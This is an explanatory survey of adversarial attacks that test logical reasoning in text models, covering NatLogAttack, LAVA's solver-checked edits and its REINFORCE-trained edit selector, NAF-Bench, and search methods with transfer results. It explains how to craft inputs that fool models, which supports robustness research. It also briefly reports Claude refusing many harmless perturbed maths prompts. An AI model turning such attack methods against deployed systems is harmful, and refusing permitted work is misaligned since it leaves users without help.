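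Two of the changes it does attempt can fail because their rules compare the new hypothesis only with the old one and ignore what else the premise says. To turn entailment into a neutral pair, the attack makes the hypothesis more specific. If the premise is "A poodle is barking", changing "An animal is barking" to "A dog is barking" follows this rule, but the premise still entails the new hypothesis. The rule for keeping a pair neutral can fail when the premise is "Rex is a poodle" and the hypothesis changes from "Rex is a brown dog", which is neutral, to "Rex is a brown spaniel", which contradicts the premise.

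The parser is another source of error. Chen and Gao tested Stanford's tool, NatLog, on 56 hand-written sentences. It marked 69.9% of the words correctly but got only 28.0% of the sentences entirely right. The sentences were deliberately tricky, and Chen and Gao were presenting a rival system, so the tool probably does better on simple text. But if it marks the downward position after "no" as upward, the attack will replace "dogs" with "animals" there and record the wrong label.

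NatLogAttack then filters the candidates by *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and keeps at most the 100 with the lowest scores. This is meant to remove replacements that use the wrong sense of a word, as well as odd or overly general ones, but the filter still lets through sentences that are logically sound and unnatural. For example, one published attack adds "on trampoline" to the end of "I can't speak German confidently at all". The logic holds because someone who can't speak German at all can't do so on a trampoline either.

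### How NatLogAttack compares with word substitution

To check their labels, Zheng and Zhu showed each successful attack to at least three crowdworkers and counted it only if a majority agreed with the intended label. The table gives this human-validated success rate, then the perplexity, for attacks that keep the label the same. SNLI is a general collection of inference problems, while MED was designed to test monotonicity. BertAttack is similar to TextFooler but gets its replacement words from BERT.

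| Victim and dataset | TextFooler | BertAttack | NatLogAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 34.5%, 15.88 | 31.6%, 17.07 | 35.7%, 14.78 |
| BERT, MED | 47.3%, 17.96 | 39.9%, 18.86 | 56.9%, 17.43 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 30.0%, 15.93 | 34.9%, 16.89 | 36.5%, 14.69 |
| RoBERTa, MED | 42.6%, 18.06 | 47.3%, 18.77 | 55.5%, 17.37 |

The logic helps a lot on MED, which contains the kind of sentence it was made for. On SNLI, NatLogAttack beats the better of the two alternatives by less than two points. Its lower perplexity is unsurprising, because it is the only one of the three that filters its candidates by perplexity, although Zheng and Zhu measured the final perplexity with a different language model. Perplexity is also only one measure of fluency.

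Attacks that change the label needed far fewer queries. Against BERT on SNLI, a successful attack took 42.8 queries on average when the label stayed the same, but only 1.0 when it changed from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. Zheng and Zhu conclude that models are more vulnerable to label-changing attacks. The human-validated success rates are more mixed, at 37.9% for entailment to contradiction and 33.4% for the reverse, compared with 35.7% for attacks that keep the label. Turning entailment into neutral worked better, with success rates of 56.8% against RoBERTa on SNLI and 52.1% on MED.

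An average of 1.0 queries is odd next to a success rate of 37.9%. The attack can try hundreds of candidates, so if many first attempts had failed, some later ones should have succeeded and raised the average. The first candidate probably fooled BERT nearly every time, and most of the other 62% would then be edits whose labels the crowdworkers rejected. One published example shows how a label can be wrong. Given the premise "Many aliens drank some coke", the attack changes "some soda" in the hypothesis to "some alcohol" and labels the result a contradiction, even though the aliens could have drunk both.

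Natural logic also limits which kinds of reasoning the attack can test. Zheng and Zhu acknowledge that the attack cannot target inference rules such as *modus tollens* (if all dogs bark and Rex does not bark, then Rex is not a dog). *LogicAttack* (Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues, 2023) covers rules of this kind and reports an average success rate of about 53%.

### What refusing sentences costs

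A template author can make the output more reliable by excluding any sentence that the template might rewrite incorrectly, but this lowers the template's *applicability*, the share of inputs it can rewrite.

How often templates can be applied depends heavily on the text. The rules of Hosseini and colleagues matched all but 31 of 930 sentences sampled from Wikipedia, though they skip sentences of more than 20 words. Yoon and colleagues could negate 11,369 of the 14,267 questions in PopQA (80%), but only 280 of the 1,200 they took from SynthWorlds (23%). Many SynthWorlds questions combine several relations, and the program skips those where the scope of the negation is unclear or where it would have to rewrite a conjunction. The judge then rejected a quarter of the remaining SynthWorlds pairs. The final benchmark contains 17.5% of the negated questions it would have had with four versions of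 every SynthWorlds question.

A hand-built grammar of English can bring templates much closer to the grammatical guarantee of a controlled language. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses one that took more than twenty years to develop. The program translates a sentence into a representation of its meaning, edits that representation, and generates a new sentence that the grammar allows. A majority of human judges accepted all of the sampled sentences with an added "may", and 82% of those that combined the past tense with the passive. But the program could transform only 19.7% of the pairs in SNLI and 21.0% of those in MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text.

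Even this grammar does not guarantee a correct label. Li and colleagues assumed that a pair becomes neutral when one sentence is in the past tense and the other in the future, yet "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating". When three experts checked 100 pairs, they agreed with the assigned label for 92% of the edits meant to preserve the original label and 76% of those meant to change it.

Refusals also change which sentences the test contains. Li and colleagues warn that their grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the pairs that remain may be unusually easy. This fits their results, in which RoBERTa-large scored 90.0% on the full set of original MNLI pairs, but between 90.9% and 95.3% on the original versions of the pairs that each type of edit could handle. The differences are small, and some of these groups contain little more than 200 pairs. Before editing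 anything, a tester can make the same comparison by running the victim model on the sentences the template accepts and on those it refuses. If the model does much worse on the refused sentences, its failure rate on the edited ones probably underestimates the rate for the text as a whole.

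## Recomputing the correct answer after an edit

A grammatical question is useless as a test if its recorded answer is wrong. Gaskell and colleagues attacked the RuleTakers data with two word-substitution methods, TextFooler and a variant of HotFlip that tries out synonyms instead of using the victim model's gradients to find the most damaging change. Judged by the original answers, HotFlip succeeded in 81% of attempts and TextFooler in 84%. The researchers then made the same word changes in the logic program behind each text and used a solver to recompute the answers. HotFlip's success rate fell to about 22% and TextFooler's to about 10%.

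In one of their examples, John is nice because tall people are nice, and he is tall if Mark is smart. Changing "Mark is smart" to "Mark is intelligent" makes the correct answer false, as changing "kind" to "gentle" did in the example about Anne. Scoring against the old answer can hide real failures as well as record false ones. If the victim still answers "true" after the edit, it is wrong but counted as robust. Because a true-or-false task has only two answers, using the old one reverses the score whenever an edit changes the correct answer.

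The corrected rates probably understate what synonym attacks could achieve. The script in alexgaskell10's repository generates all the attacks before it recomputes the correct answers, so HotFlip and TextFooler searched for edits that change the victim model's answer. They could not search for edits that change the correct answer but leave the model's answer the same.

The corrections also treat "smart" and "intelligent" as unrelated attributes, which most English speakers would dispute. This is reasonable for a victim model trained on RuleTakers, where "kind" and "nice" are separate attributes and equating them would produce errors. It would be harder to defend for a general-purpose assistant.

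The same problem arises outside logic puzzles. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to relabel texts altered by five attacks. On the inference dataset MNLI, three of the attacks changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases, and a fourth did so more often. On AGNews, a dataset for classifying news articles by topic, the figure was between 11% and 32%. Gupta and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the correct answer stays the same. This removes the false successes, but it also discards every case where the correct answer changed and the model kept its old answer, which recomputing the correct answer would retain.

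### The solver step

LAVA recomputes the answer as follows:

1. It applies each edit to the English text and to the logic program.
2. It gives the edited program and query to ProbLog, a version of the programming language Prolog that can also handle probabilities.
3. It takes ProbLog's result as the new correct answer.
4. It compares the victim's answer with the new one.

The network that chooses the edits also learns from the recomputed answer. If it learned from the original one, it could get better at producing invalid attacks.

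When used alone, question flipping reverses the correct answer, equivalence substitution preserves it, and sentence elimination can do either. The effect of elimination is partly predictable if the context contains no "not", because deleting a sentence can then remove conclusions but not add any. A positive query that was false therefore stays false.

In combination, flipping still reverses whatever the answer would otherwise have been, but substitution loses its guarantee.

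The solver fails on fewer than 2% of LAVA's edited texts, because they contain *negative cycles*, where a statement depends on its own negation. For example, take this context:

> Anne is kind. Bob is young. If Anne is not kind then Bob is young.

Suppose the attack turns the first fact into a rule and deletes the second:

> If Bob is young then Anne is kind. If Anne is not kind then Bob is young.

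Suppose the only rules are that Bob is young if Anne is not kind, and that Anne is kind if Bob is young. If Anne is not kind, then Bob is young, which makes her kind. Assuming she is kind also fails, because that requires Bob to be young, which in turn requires her not to be kind. As *smProbLog* (2023) explains, ProbLog requires each program to have a single model in which every statement is either true or false, and a cycle through negation can leave statements undefined.

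Clark and colleagues meant to keep such cycles out of the original data by accepting only *stratified* contexts, whose statements can be sorted into layers so that each "not" refers only to a lower layer. However, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) report in *ProofWriter* that a bug let a few unstratified contexts through, so some of LAVA's failures may not be due to its edits.

LAVA counts these cases as failed attacks. Excluding them would make little difference, raising its success rate against RoBERTa-large from 28.6% to at most 29.2%. Logging them separately is still useful, since a template that often creates cycles probably needs fixing.

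A bug in the solver could corrupt many more answers. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) guards against this by checking the meaning of its RuleTakers data against separate implementations that use other kinds of solver.

### Deriving both answers in a published attack

The attack on Dave from the section on controlled languages shows how hard it is to predict an answer from the templates alone. The original context has seven facts:

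- Charlie is blue and furry (two facts).
- Dave is big and smart (two facts).
- Erin is big.
- Fiona is blue and round (two facts).

It also has six rules, which apply to everyone:

- round → red
- red → smart
- smart → furry
- furry and smart → nice
- nice and red → furry
- nice and furry → big

The original query is "Dave is not big". The context states that Dave is big, so the correct answer is false. The same answer also follows from the rules, because Dave is smart, therefore furry, therefore nice, and therefore big. Deleting the fact "Dave is big" would not have changed the answer.

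LAVA flips the query to "Dave is big", deletes three facts and turns three others into rules:

- Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry → Dave is smart
- Fiona is round and Charlie is furry → Dave is big
- Fiona is round and Dave is big → Erin is big

LAVA makes all seven edits at once, but applying them one after another shows where the answer changes.

| Edit | Does it follow that Dave is big? | Correct answer to the query |
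|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the context states it | False ("Dave is not big") |
| Flip the query | Yes | True ("Dave is big") |
| Turn the three facts into rules | Yes, because Fiona is round and Charlie is furry | True |
| Delete "Charlie is blue" | Yes, for the same reason | True |
| Delete "Fiona is round" | Yes, because Dave is still smart, which makes him furry, nice and big | True |
| Delete "Charlie is furry" | No | False |

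After the last deletion, the only remaining fact is that Fiona is blue. Both new rules about Dave also require Charlie to be furry. Under the general rules, Charlie could be furry only if he were red, and red only if he were round, which nothing in the context establishes. The same rules cannot make Dave big either, because he too would have to be round.

The correct answer is therefore false both before and after the attack. The original query is false because Dave is big, and the new one because nothing shows that he is.

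A tester who relied on the usual effects of flipping and substitution, and assumed that the deletions were harmless, would have expected "true". The victim model also answered "true", so the tester would have recorded the model's mistake as correct.

Three of the edits do not change the correct answer: deleting "Charlie is blue", deleting "Fiona is round" and replacing "Erin is big". The replacement may still have caused the victim's error, because it makes "Dave is big" a condition of a rule, and victims often err when the query is such a condition. A tester could check by restoring the fact about Erin and running the query again. The correct answer would still be false, so if the victim now answered correctly, the rule about Erin would be the likely cause of the error.

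### When flipping does not reverse the answer

Question flipping reverses the answer only when "true" and "false" are the only possibilities. Tafjord and colleagues made two versions of the RuleTakers data, one with the closed-world assumption and one with the open-world assumption. They differ when the context proves neither a statement nor its negation:

| What the context proves | Query | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
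|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is nice | Anne is nice | True | True |
| Anne is nice | Anne is not nice | False | False |
| Nothing either way | Anne is nice | False | Unknown |
| Nothing either way | Anne is not nice | True | Unknown |

In the open-world version, a third of the queries have the answer "unknown", and negating them doesn't change that answer. A model that gives the same answer to a query and its negation may therefore be correct in this version, whereas in the other version it has overlooked the "not".

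Deletion also has different effects in closed-world and open-world contexts. In the closed-world example about Colin the bird, deleting "Colin is wounded" made "Colin can fly" true. In the open-world version, the condition "not abnormal" must be proved, so the answer is "unknown" both before and after the deletion. In general, deleting a sentence from an open-world context can change "true" or "false" to "unknown", but it cannot create a new conclusion.

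An open-world solver must try to prove both the query and its negation. If it proves both, the context contradicts itself and the tester should discard the example.

### NAF-Bench: four readings of "not"

For a context with a negative cycle, even specifying a closed world may not settle the answer. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, built a benchmark called NAF-Bench from such cases to test whether models can follow a specified reading of "not". It covers four readings:

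- *SLDNF*, the procedure that Prolog uses, tries to prove a statement and treats "not" as satisfied if the attempt fails. In a negative cycle, the attempt never ends.
- The *well-founded* reading has a third value, "undefined", for statements that a negative cycle leaves unsettled.
- The *credulous* reading accepts a statement if it is true in at least one stable model. A *stable model* is a set of statements that reproduces itself: if we assume that exactly these statements are true and apply the rules, we get the same set back.
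- The *skeptical* reading accepts a statement if it is true in every stable model.

The two rules about Anne and Bob have no stable model. By contrast, the rules "If Anne is not kind then Bob is kind" and "If Bob is not kind then Anne is kind" have two, one where only Anne is kind and one where only Bob is. Suppose we also add rules that make Carol happy if either of them is kind. The four readings then give these answers:

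| Reading | No stable model: "Anne is kind" | Two stable models: "Anne is kind" | Two stable models: "Carol is happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLDNF | Never finishes | Never finishes | Never finishes |
| Well-founded | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Credulous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skeptical | Yes | No | Yes |

The skeptical answer in the first column is "yes" because there are no stable models, and therefore none in which Anne is not kind.

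NAF-Bench generates logic programs of these three kinds, plus controls without negative cycles, for which all four readings give the same answer. SWI-Prolog computes the answer under SLDNF, clingo computes the answers for the two readings based on stable models, and a separate solver handles the well-founded reading. The generator keeps a program only if its four answers match the intended pattern, and templates then turn it into English.

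The main test has 30 programs of each kind, all of similar size. Bao and colleagues gave each program to six models five times, once with each reading named in the prompt and once with no reading named. They also put the rules in four orders, which leaves the correct answers unchanged. The table gives accuracy under each named reading, then how often a model's answer changed when the rules were reordered.

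| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF | Changed with rule order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% | 54% |
| Llama3-8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% | 67% |

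In most of its errors, o4-mini correctly identified the cycle as undefined but then treated "undefined" as "false" when evaluating what depended on it.

Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78% and 81% on the controls, but 30–52% on the other kinds of programs. Accuracy did not fall steadily when Bao and colleagues made the programs larger, so program size does not explain the gap.

Some of the open models' correct answers were also lucky. On the programs with no stable model, Llama3-8B got 25 of 30 right under the skeptical reading but only 2 of 30 under the credulous one. A model would get similar scores if it followed the rules forward to "yes" without noticing the cycle. But DeepSeek-R1's 31% on the well-founded reading understates its reasoning. When the correct answer was "undefined", its written reasoning reached that conclusion 80% of the time, but it chose the matching option only 26%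 of the time.

When the prompt named no reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 programs. They answered "yes" when the query was true in every stable model and at least one existed, and otherwise said that the answer could not be determined. This is a sensible policy, but it matches none of the four readings. A tester who used the well-founded answers without saying so would mark both models wrong on 30 of the 120 programs.

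Bao and colleagues also asked the open models only to translate the English into a logic program, while a solver did the reasoning. On 44 programs with the well-founded reading, accuracy rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 74% for Llama3-8B. The models therefore had trouble mainly with applying the reading, though they still made translation errors.

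The perfect scores come from artificial programs of a single size, so the models might still fail on longer or more complex ones. The open models in the main test are also small and dated. On a harder public version of the benchmark, the newer Gemma4-31B scored 98.7% on the well-founded reading and 77.9% on the skeptical one.

### What to do without a solver

Most texts have no logic program behind them, but a language model can sometimes help connect the English to logic. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edit the logical forms of existing problems, for example by changing "or" to "and". A solver then checks whether the answer has changed and supplies the new one if it has. Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash revises the original sentence to match the edited logic.

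The solver guarantees only that the answer fits the logical form, so the answer can still be wrong for the English text if the translation contains an error. Thatikonda and colleagues had people check a sample of the revised sentences and found high agreement.

In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a prover changed 378 answers based on automatically written logical forms, and 52 of the changes were wrong. In 41 of those 52, the premises contradicted each other, which in classical logic makes every statement provable. The prover tried the hypothesis before its negation, so it labelled all 41 "true". One common cause was an "either … or" premise whose logical form allowed both options. Checking the premises for contradictions first would have caught these 41 errors, but not those that came from consistent logical forms.

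If no logical form is available, a tester can use only edits that preserve the answer. Reordering the rules is one such edit, and it changed the open models' answers in more than half of the cases in NAF-Bench. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to detect an error, because two different answers to equivalent questions cannot both be right.

Adding a seemingly irrelevant fact can change the correct answer. Tafjord and colleagues found rules in the original data such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy". Adding "Zoe is tall" to a context with this rule introduces someone who is not known to be blue, which could make Bob happy. It is safer to give an existing person an attribute that no rule mentions.

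When an edit may change the answer, people can supply the new one, but checking an attack as intricate as the one on Dave by hand would be slow and error-prone. Language models are cheaper, but Gupta and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 got 10–20% of their labels wrong. At those rates, if each question has two possible answers and the labelling errors are independent of the tested model's errors, a model that fails on 10% of the questions would appear to fail on 18–26%.

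The remaining option is to use a score that does not need a unique correct answer. Yoon and colleagues check whether a model changes its answer when they negate the question. A model could pass this check with an irrelevant answer, such as "banana" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, so they also check that the new answer is of the right kind, in this case a city. When the eight models changed their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, so the main problem was failing to change the answer at all.

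This score could still be misleadingly high for a model that switches answers whenever the wording changes. Control edits, which should leave the answer unchanged, can reveal this behavior. *DeltaLogic* (2026), which edits the premises of existing logic problems, includes such edits and records how often a model changes its answer anyway.

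## Choosing which edits to apply

Three templates can turn one short context into tens of thousands of different texts. A tester can rarely try them all on every question, so the attack must include a method for selecting which ones to try.

### Counting the possible texts

The context about Dave has seven facts and six rules. An attack can keep, delete or replace each fact, keep or delete each rule, and keep or flip the query. That gives 3⁷ × 2⁶ × 2 = 279,936 combinations, including the one that changes nothing.

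LAVA allows at most three deletions and three substitutions, to keep the text close to the original. To count the combinations that remain, first choose which facts to replace, then choose up to three of the other sentences to delete:

| Facts replaced | Ways to choose them | Ways to delete 0, 1, 2 or 3 other sentences | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 13 + 78 + 286 = 378 | 378 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 | 2,093 |
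| 2 | 21 | 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 | 4,872 |
| 3 | 35 | 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 | 6,160 |

The total is 13,503, and the choice of whether to flip the query doubles it to 27,006.

The *reachable set* is all the texts that the templates can produce from one input within the permitted number of edits. It is larger still, because each new rule needs conditions. If every new rule takes two of the other six facts as its conditions, as in the published attack, there are 15 ways to write each rule, and the reachable set grows to about 44 million texts.

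Word substitution produces even more altered versions. A text with W words and T possible substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 of them, as *Searching for a Search Method* points out. Ten words with eight substitutes each give about 3.5 billion.

### Enumeration and search

When the set of edits is small and fixed, a tester can apply all of them. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 deterministic perturbations to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and tested eight models. The frontier models mostly handled the altered problems, except that Claude refused many of the prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average across the perturbations, and up to 100% on some. Because every model faced every perturbation, the results don't depend on which edits were chosen from the set.

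Trying every possible text becomes impractical once edits can be combined. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, define the set of reachable texts much as LAVA does, by listing the allowed edits and capping each one. They could enumerate the 68,002 versions of a 56-word text with up to four common words deleted and two words replaced by synonyms, but they considered 7.5 million versions infeasible. By that standard, a tester could try all 27,006 combinations for Dave, with one fixed choice of conditions for each, but not all 44 million texts. Even the smaller number becomes a problem across a whole dataset. If each of the 20,192 questions in the RuleTakers test set had as many combinations as Dave's, the victim would have to answer about 545 million questions.

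The alternative is to search, using the victim model's outputs to decide which edit to try next. *Searching for a Search Method* compares several ways to do this for word substitution. *Greedy* search tries every single edit, keeps the one that most reduces the victim's confidence in the correct answer, and repeats. *Beam* search does the same but keeps several candidates at each step. Another method needs fewer queries because it first ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the victim's confidence, then edits them in that order. Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation both develop a population of texts at once.

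The table gives the success rate against BERT, then the average number of queries per successful attack. Every method used the same WordNet substitutes and the same constraints, with no limit on queries.

| Method | Short film reviews | Longer Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.4%, 24 | 53.9%, 118 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 54.0%, 40 | 54.3%, 238 |
| Greedy | 59.4%, 69 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
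| Beam, keeping eight | 65.8%, 303 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6%, 1,063 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4%, 2,078 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

On the short reviews, beam search does about 12 points better than taking the words in random order, but it takes nearly 13 times as much computation. The random-order method randomizes only the order of the words. It still tries all the substitutes for each word and keeps the most damaging one.

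Greedy search could also work with LAVA's templates. For the question about Dave, its first step would take 21 queries: 13 deletions, seven substitutions and one flip. But it can miss attacks whose edits only work together. Deleting only "Dave is big" does not change the correct answer, because the rules also prove that Dave is big, so greedy search might discard a deletion that matters later. Beam search is less likely to discard it.

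### How LAVA's selector works

These searches start from scratch with every new text. LAVA instead trains a network, the selector, on many questions, so that it can propose edits for a new question without querying the victim first. It works as follows:

1. **Encode the text.** A transformer reads the query and the context together and produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The selector averages the vectors within each sentence, which leaves one vector for the query and one for each sentence of the context.
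2. **Compute the probabilities.** Three small networks, called output heads, turn these vectors into probabilities. One gives the probability of deleting each sentence, another the probability of replacing it, and the third the probability of flipping the query. A context of N sentences therefore gets 2N + 1 probabilities, or 27 for Dave's 13 sentences. Six of the 27 have no use, because they concern replacing rules, and the template replaces only facts.
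3. **Draw the edits.** The program makes a random yes-or-no choice for each possible edit, using these probabilities.
4. **Apply them and recompute the answer.** The templates change the text and the logic program, and the solver finds the new correct answer.
5. **Query the victim.** The victim reads the new text and gives a probability for each answer.
6. **Update the selector.** If the victim gave the wrong answer a high probability, training makes this choice of edits more likely, and otherwise less likely.

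The program draws the conditions of a new rule at random rather than letting the selector choose them. The selector can learn that replacing "Dave is big" tends to work, but not that "Fiona is round" makes a good condition, so the search covers much of the reachable set only by chance.

Training the selector requires the victim's probabilities but no access to its internals. Gaskell and colleagues trained it for five passes through the data on a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory. According to the README in alexgaskell10's repository, the whole pipeline, including training the victim before and after the attack, takes one to two days. The synonym attacks need no training but take several days because their implementations are very slow.

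### The training objective

Let e be one complete choice of edits, p(e) the probability that the selector draws it, and w(e) the probability that the victim then gives to the wrong answer, as determined by the solver. The selector should make the victim's average probability of error as high as possible. Gaskell and colleagues start from the logarithm of this average:

> J = log Σ p(e) w(e)

The sum runs over every possible choice of edits. Following Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, they replace J with a quantity that is easier to estimate from samples:

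> L = Σ p(e) log w(e)

L is never greater than J, because the logarithm is a concave function, and for concave functions the average of the logs cannot exceed the log of the average (*Jensen's inequality*). Suppose the selector draws two choices equally often, and the victim gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Then J = log 0.5 = −0.69, while L = ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) = −1.20. Raising L therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for J. (Gaskell and colleagues state the inequality for convex functions, which the logarithm is not, but their bound is correct.)

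To improve the selector, training needs the gradient of L, which gives the direction in which to adjust the selector's parameters. Only p(e) depends on those parameters, so the gradient is

> ∇L = Σ log w(e) ∇p(e)

This sum still has thousands of terms. But ∇p(e) = p(e) ∇log p(e), so it equals

> ∇L = Σ p(e) log w(e) ∇log p(e)

which is an average over the selector's own draws. The program can estimate it by drawing some edits, querying the victim and multiplying log w(e) by ∇log p(e). This method is known as REINFORCE, and log w(e) serves as the reward.

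The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. One reason is that the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every draw pushes its own edits towards being less likely, and good edits gain only because the others lose more. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b, for which LAVA uses a moving average of recent rewards:

> ∇L = Σ p(e) (log w(e) − b) ∇log p(e)

If b is −1.5, a reward of −0.5 counts as +1 and a reward of −3 as −1.5, so edits that do better than usual become more likely. Subtracting b doesn't change the average gradient. It adds −b Σ ∇p(e), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore sum to zero. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) recommends using a baseline because it reduces the noise with little extra computation.

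Mnih and Gregor train a second network to predict a baseline for each input. This could also help LAVA, because some questions are much harder to attack than others. When a question is nearly impossible to attack, every reward falls far below the moving average, and the program becomes less likely to choose whatever edits it drew. These adjustments cancel out over many draws, but they add noise.

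All the edits in a draw share one reward, which also adds noise. In the attack on Dave, the selector receives as much credit for deleting "Charlie is blue", which did not affect the correct answer, as for deleting "Charlie is furry", which did. The selector can learn which deletion matters only from many more draws.

### Why the reward needs the recomputed answer

Suppose the selector deletes "Anne is kind", which makes the query "Anne is nice" false, and the victim correctly answers "false" with 95% confidence. If the reward uses the recomputed answer, the wrong answer is "true", which the victim gives a probability of 0.05, so the reward is log 0.05 = −3.0. If it used the original answer, the victim's correct response would count as an error, and the reward would be log 0.95 = −0.05, close to the maximum.

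A selector trained with the original answers would therefore learn to make edits that change the correct answer, most easily by negating every query. The better the victim model handled negation, the more false successes this attack would score. Correcting the answers after training would expose those false successes, but the selector would still have learned the wrong strategy.

Some recent attacks still reward the attacker when the victim departs from its original answer. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses REINFORCE to train an attacker, which replaces words and punctuation in natural language inference problems. The reward combines the drop in the victim's confidence in the original label with a score for similarity of meaning. The attacks reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers to about 2% within 20 queries. In one example, replacing the full stop after "people"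 with a "g" changed the prediction from entailment to neutral, although the original label is clearly still right. In general, though, similarity is a weak safeguard, as the change from "smart" to "intelligent" showed, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to edits that changed the correct label.

### What the trained selector adds

Gaskell and colleagues compared LAVA with two selectors that use the same templates without any training. The random selector gives every edit a probability of 0.5. The other favours sentences that share more words than usual with the query. Against RoBERTa-large, with one attempt per question, the success rates were:

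- 10.4% for random selection
- 12.1% for selection by word overlap
- 28.6% for LAVA

The three attacks kept similar amounts of the original text, so LAVA did not outperform the other two by changing more. Comparing LAVA with the synonym attacks is less informative because those attacks make different edits, so a higher success rate could come from the edits themselves as easily as from how an attack chooses among them.

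Even random selection does a lot of damage. RoBERTa-large gets only 0.7% of the original questions wrong, so its error rate rises about fifteenfold.

Word overlap helps little, perhaps because important sentences often share no words with the query. "All smart people are furry" is part of a proof that Dave is big, but it mentions neither Dave nor his size. A tester with a solver could do better by targeting the sentences that the solver uses in its proof.

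LAVA's success rate was 30.1% against RoBERTa-base and 52.5% against DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model. The 52.5% figure needs adjusting because DistilRoBERTa already got 24.3% of the original questions wrong.

### Keeping the best of 16 attempts

The selector draws its edits at random, so repeated attempts on the same question can produce different edits. Making 16 attempts per question and keeping the one that best fooled the victim model raised the success rate against RoBERTa-large to 47% or 49% (the paper gives both figures).

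This is much less than the 1 − (1 − 0.286)¹⁶ = 99.5% expected if each attempt had a 28.6% chance of success on every question, because the chance varies between questions. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains that, for repeated attempts at programming problems, the formula should be applied to each problem separately and the results averaged. If half of the questions had a 57% chance per attempt and the rest had none, the single-attempt rate would still be about 28.6%, but 16 attempts would succeed on only half of the questions.

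This is partly because LAVA never succeeded on the 20% of questions where no fact or rule in the context bears on the query. That alone would still allow a success rate of nearly 80%, so the selector may also be a limit. L is highest when the selector always makes the best choice for a question, so training does not reward variety, and 16 draws from a confident selector may be nearly identical. Mnih and Gregor's objective includes a term that favours variety, but it cancels out in LAVA's version. The questions on which all 16 attempts failed may therefore have weaknesses in parts of the reachable set that the selector rarely tries.

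Random selection would need at least four attempts per question to match LAVA's 28.6%, and probably more, because on some questions every attempt fails. If the tester can easily run more queries and has only a few hundred questions, random sampling may still be a better use of time than training a selector.

### Whether the attacks work on other models

An attack *transfers* if a text that fools one model also fools another. Of LAVA's successful attacks on RoBERTa-large, 84.4% also fooled RoBERTa-base, compared with 64.6% for TextFooler and 55.1% for HotFlip. About 24% of all LAVA's attempts fooled both models, compared with 7% for TextFooler and 12% for HotFlip.

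LAVA's transfer rate was between 80.2% and 84.4% across four pairings of the three victim models. The lowest rate, from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large, is the most impressive because RoBERTa-large is the stronger model and rarely makes mistakes on unedited questions. High transfer to DistilRoBERTa is less impressive because it is often wrong even on unedited questions.

These rates are unusually high for the time. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* reported in 2019 that text attacks became drastically less effective on new models or data. But LAVA's three victim models are all versions of RoBERTa trained on the same dataset, so they could easily share weaknesses that a different kind of model would not have.

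### Average failures and worst cases

Applying edits at random estimates how often the victim fails on a typical text from the reachable set. A search tests whether the victim fails on any text in that set by looking for the worst one. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) likewise defines worst-case performance using the largest error over all permitted changes to each input, averaged over the inputs.

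Random edits and worst-case edits can give very different results. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, noted that image classifiers handle random noise fairly well but still fail on carefully chosen changes. For text, suppose a model answers every question in three different wordings and gets a different 10% of the questions wrong with each. Its accuracy is 90% with each wording, but it answers only 70% of the questions correctly in all three. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore reports two gaps between the best and worst wording, one for the dataset as a whole (zero in this example) and one averaged over individual questions (30 points).

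The average is the right measure for someone who expects harmless variation in the inputs, if the random edits resemble that variation. Few users delete sentences from their own questions at random, so the random selector's 10.4% does not predict failures in ordinary use. The worst case matters when someone is trying to break the model or a developer wants to find its weaknesses before release.

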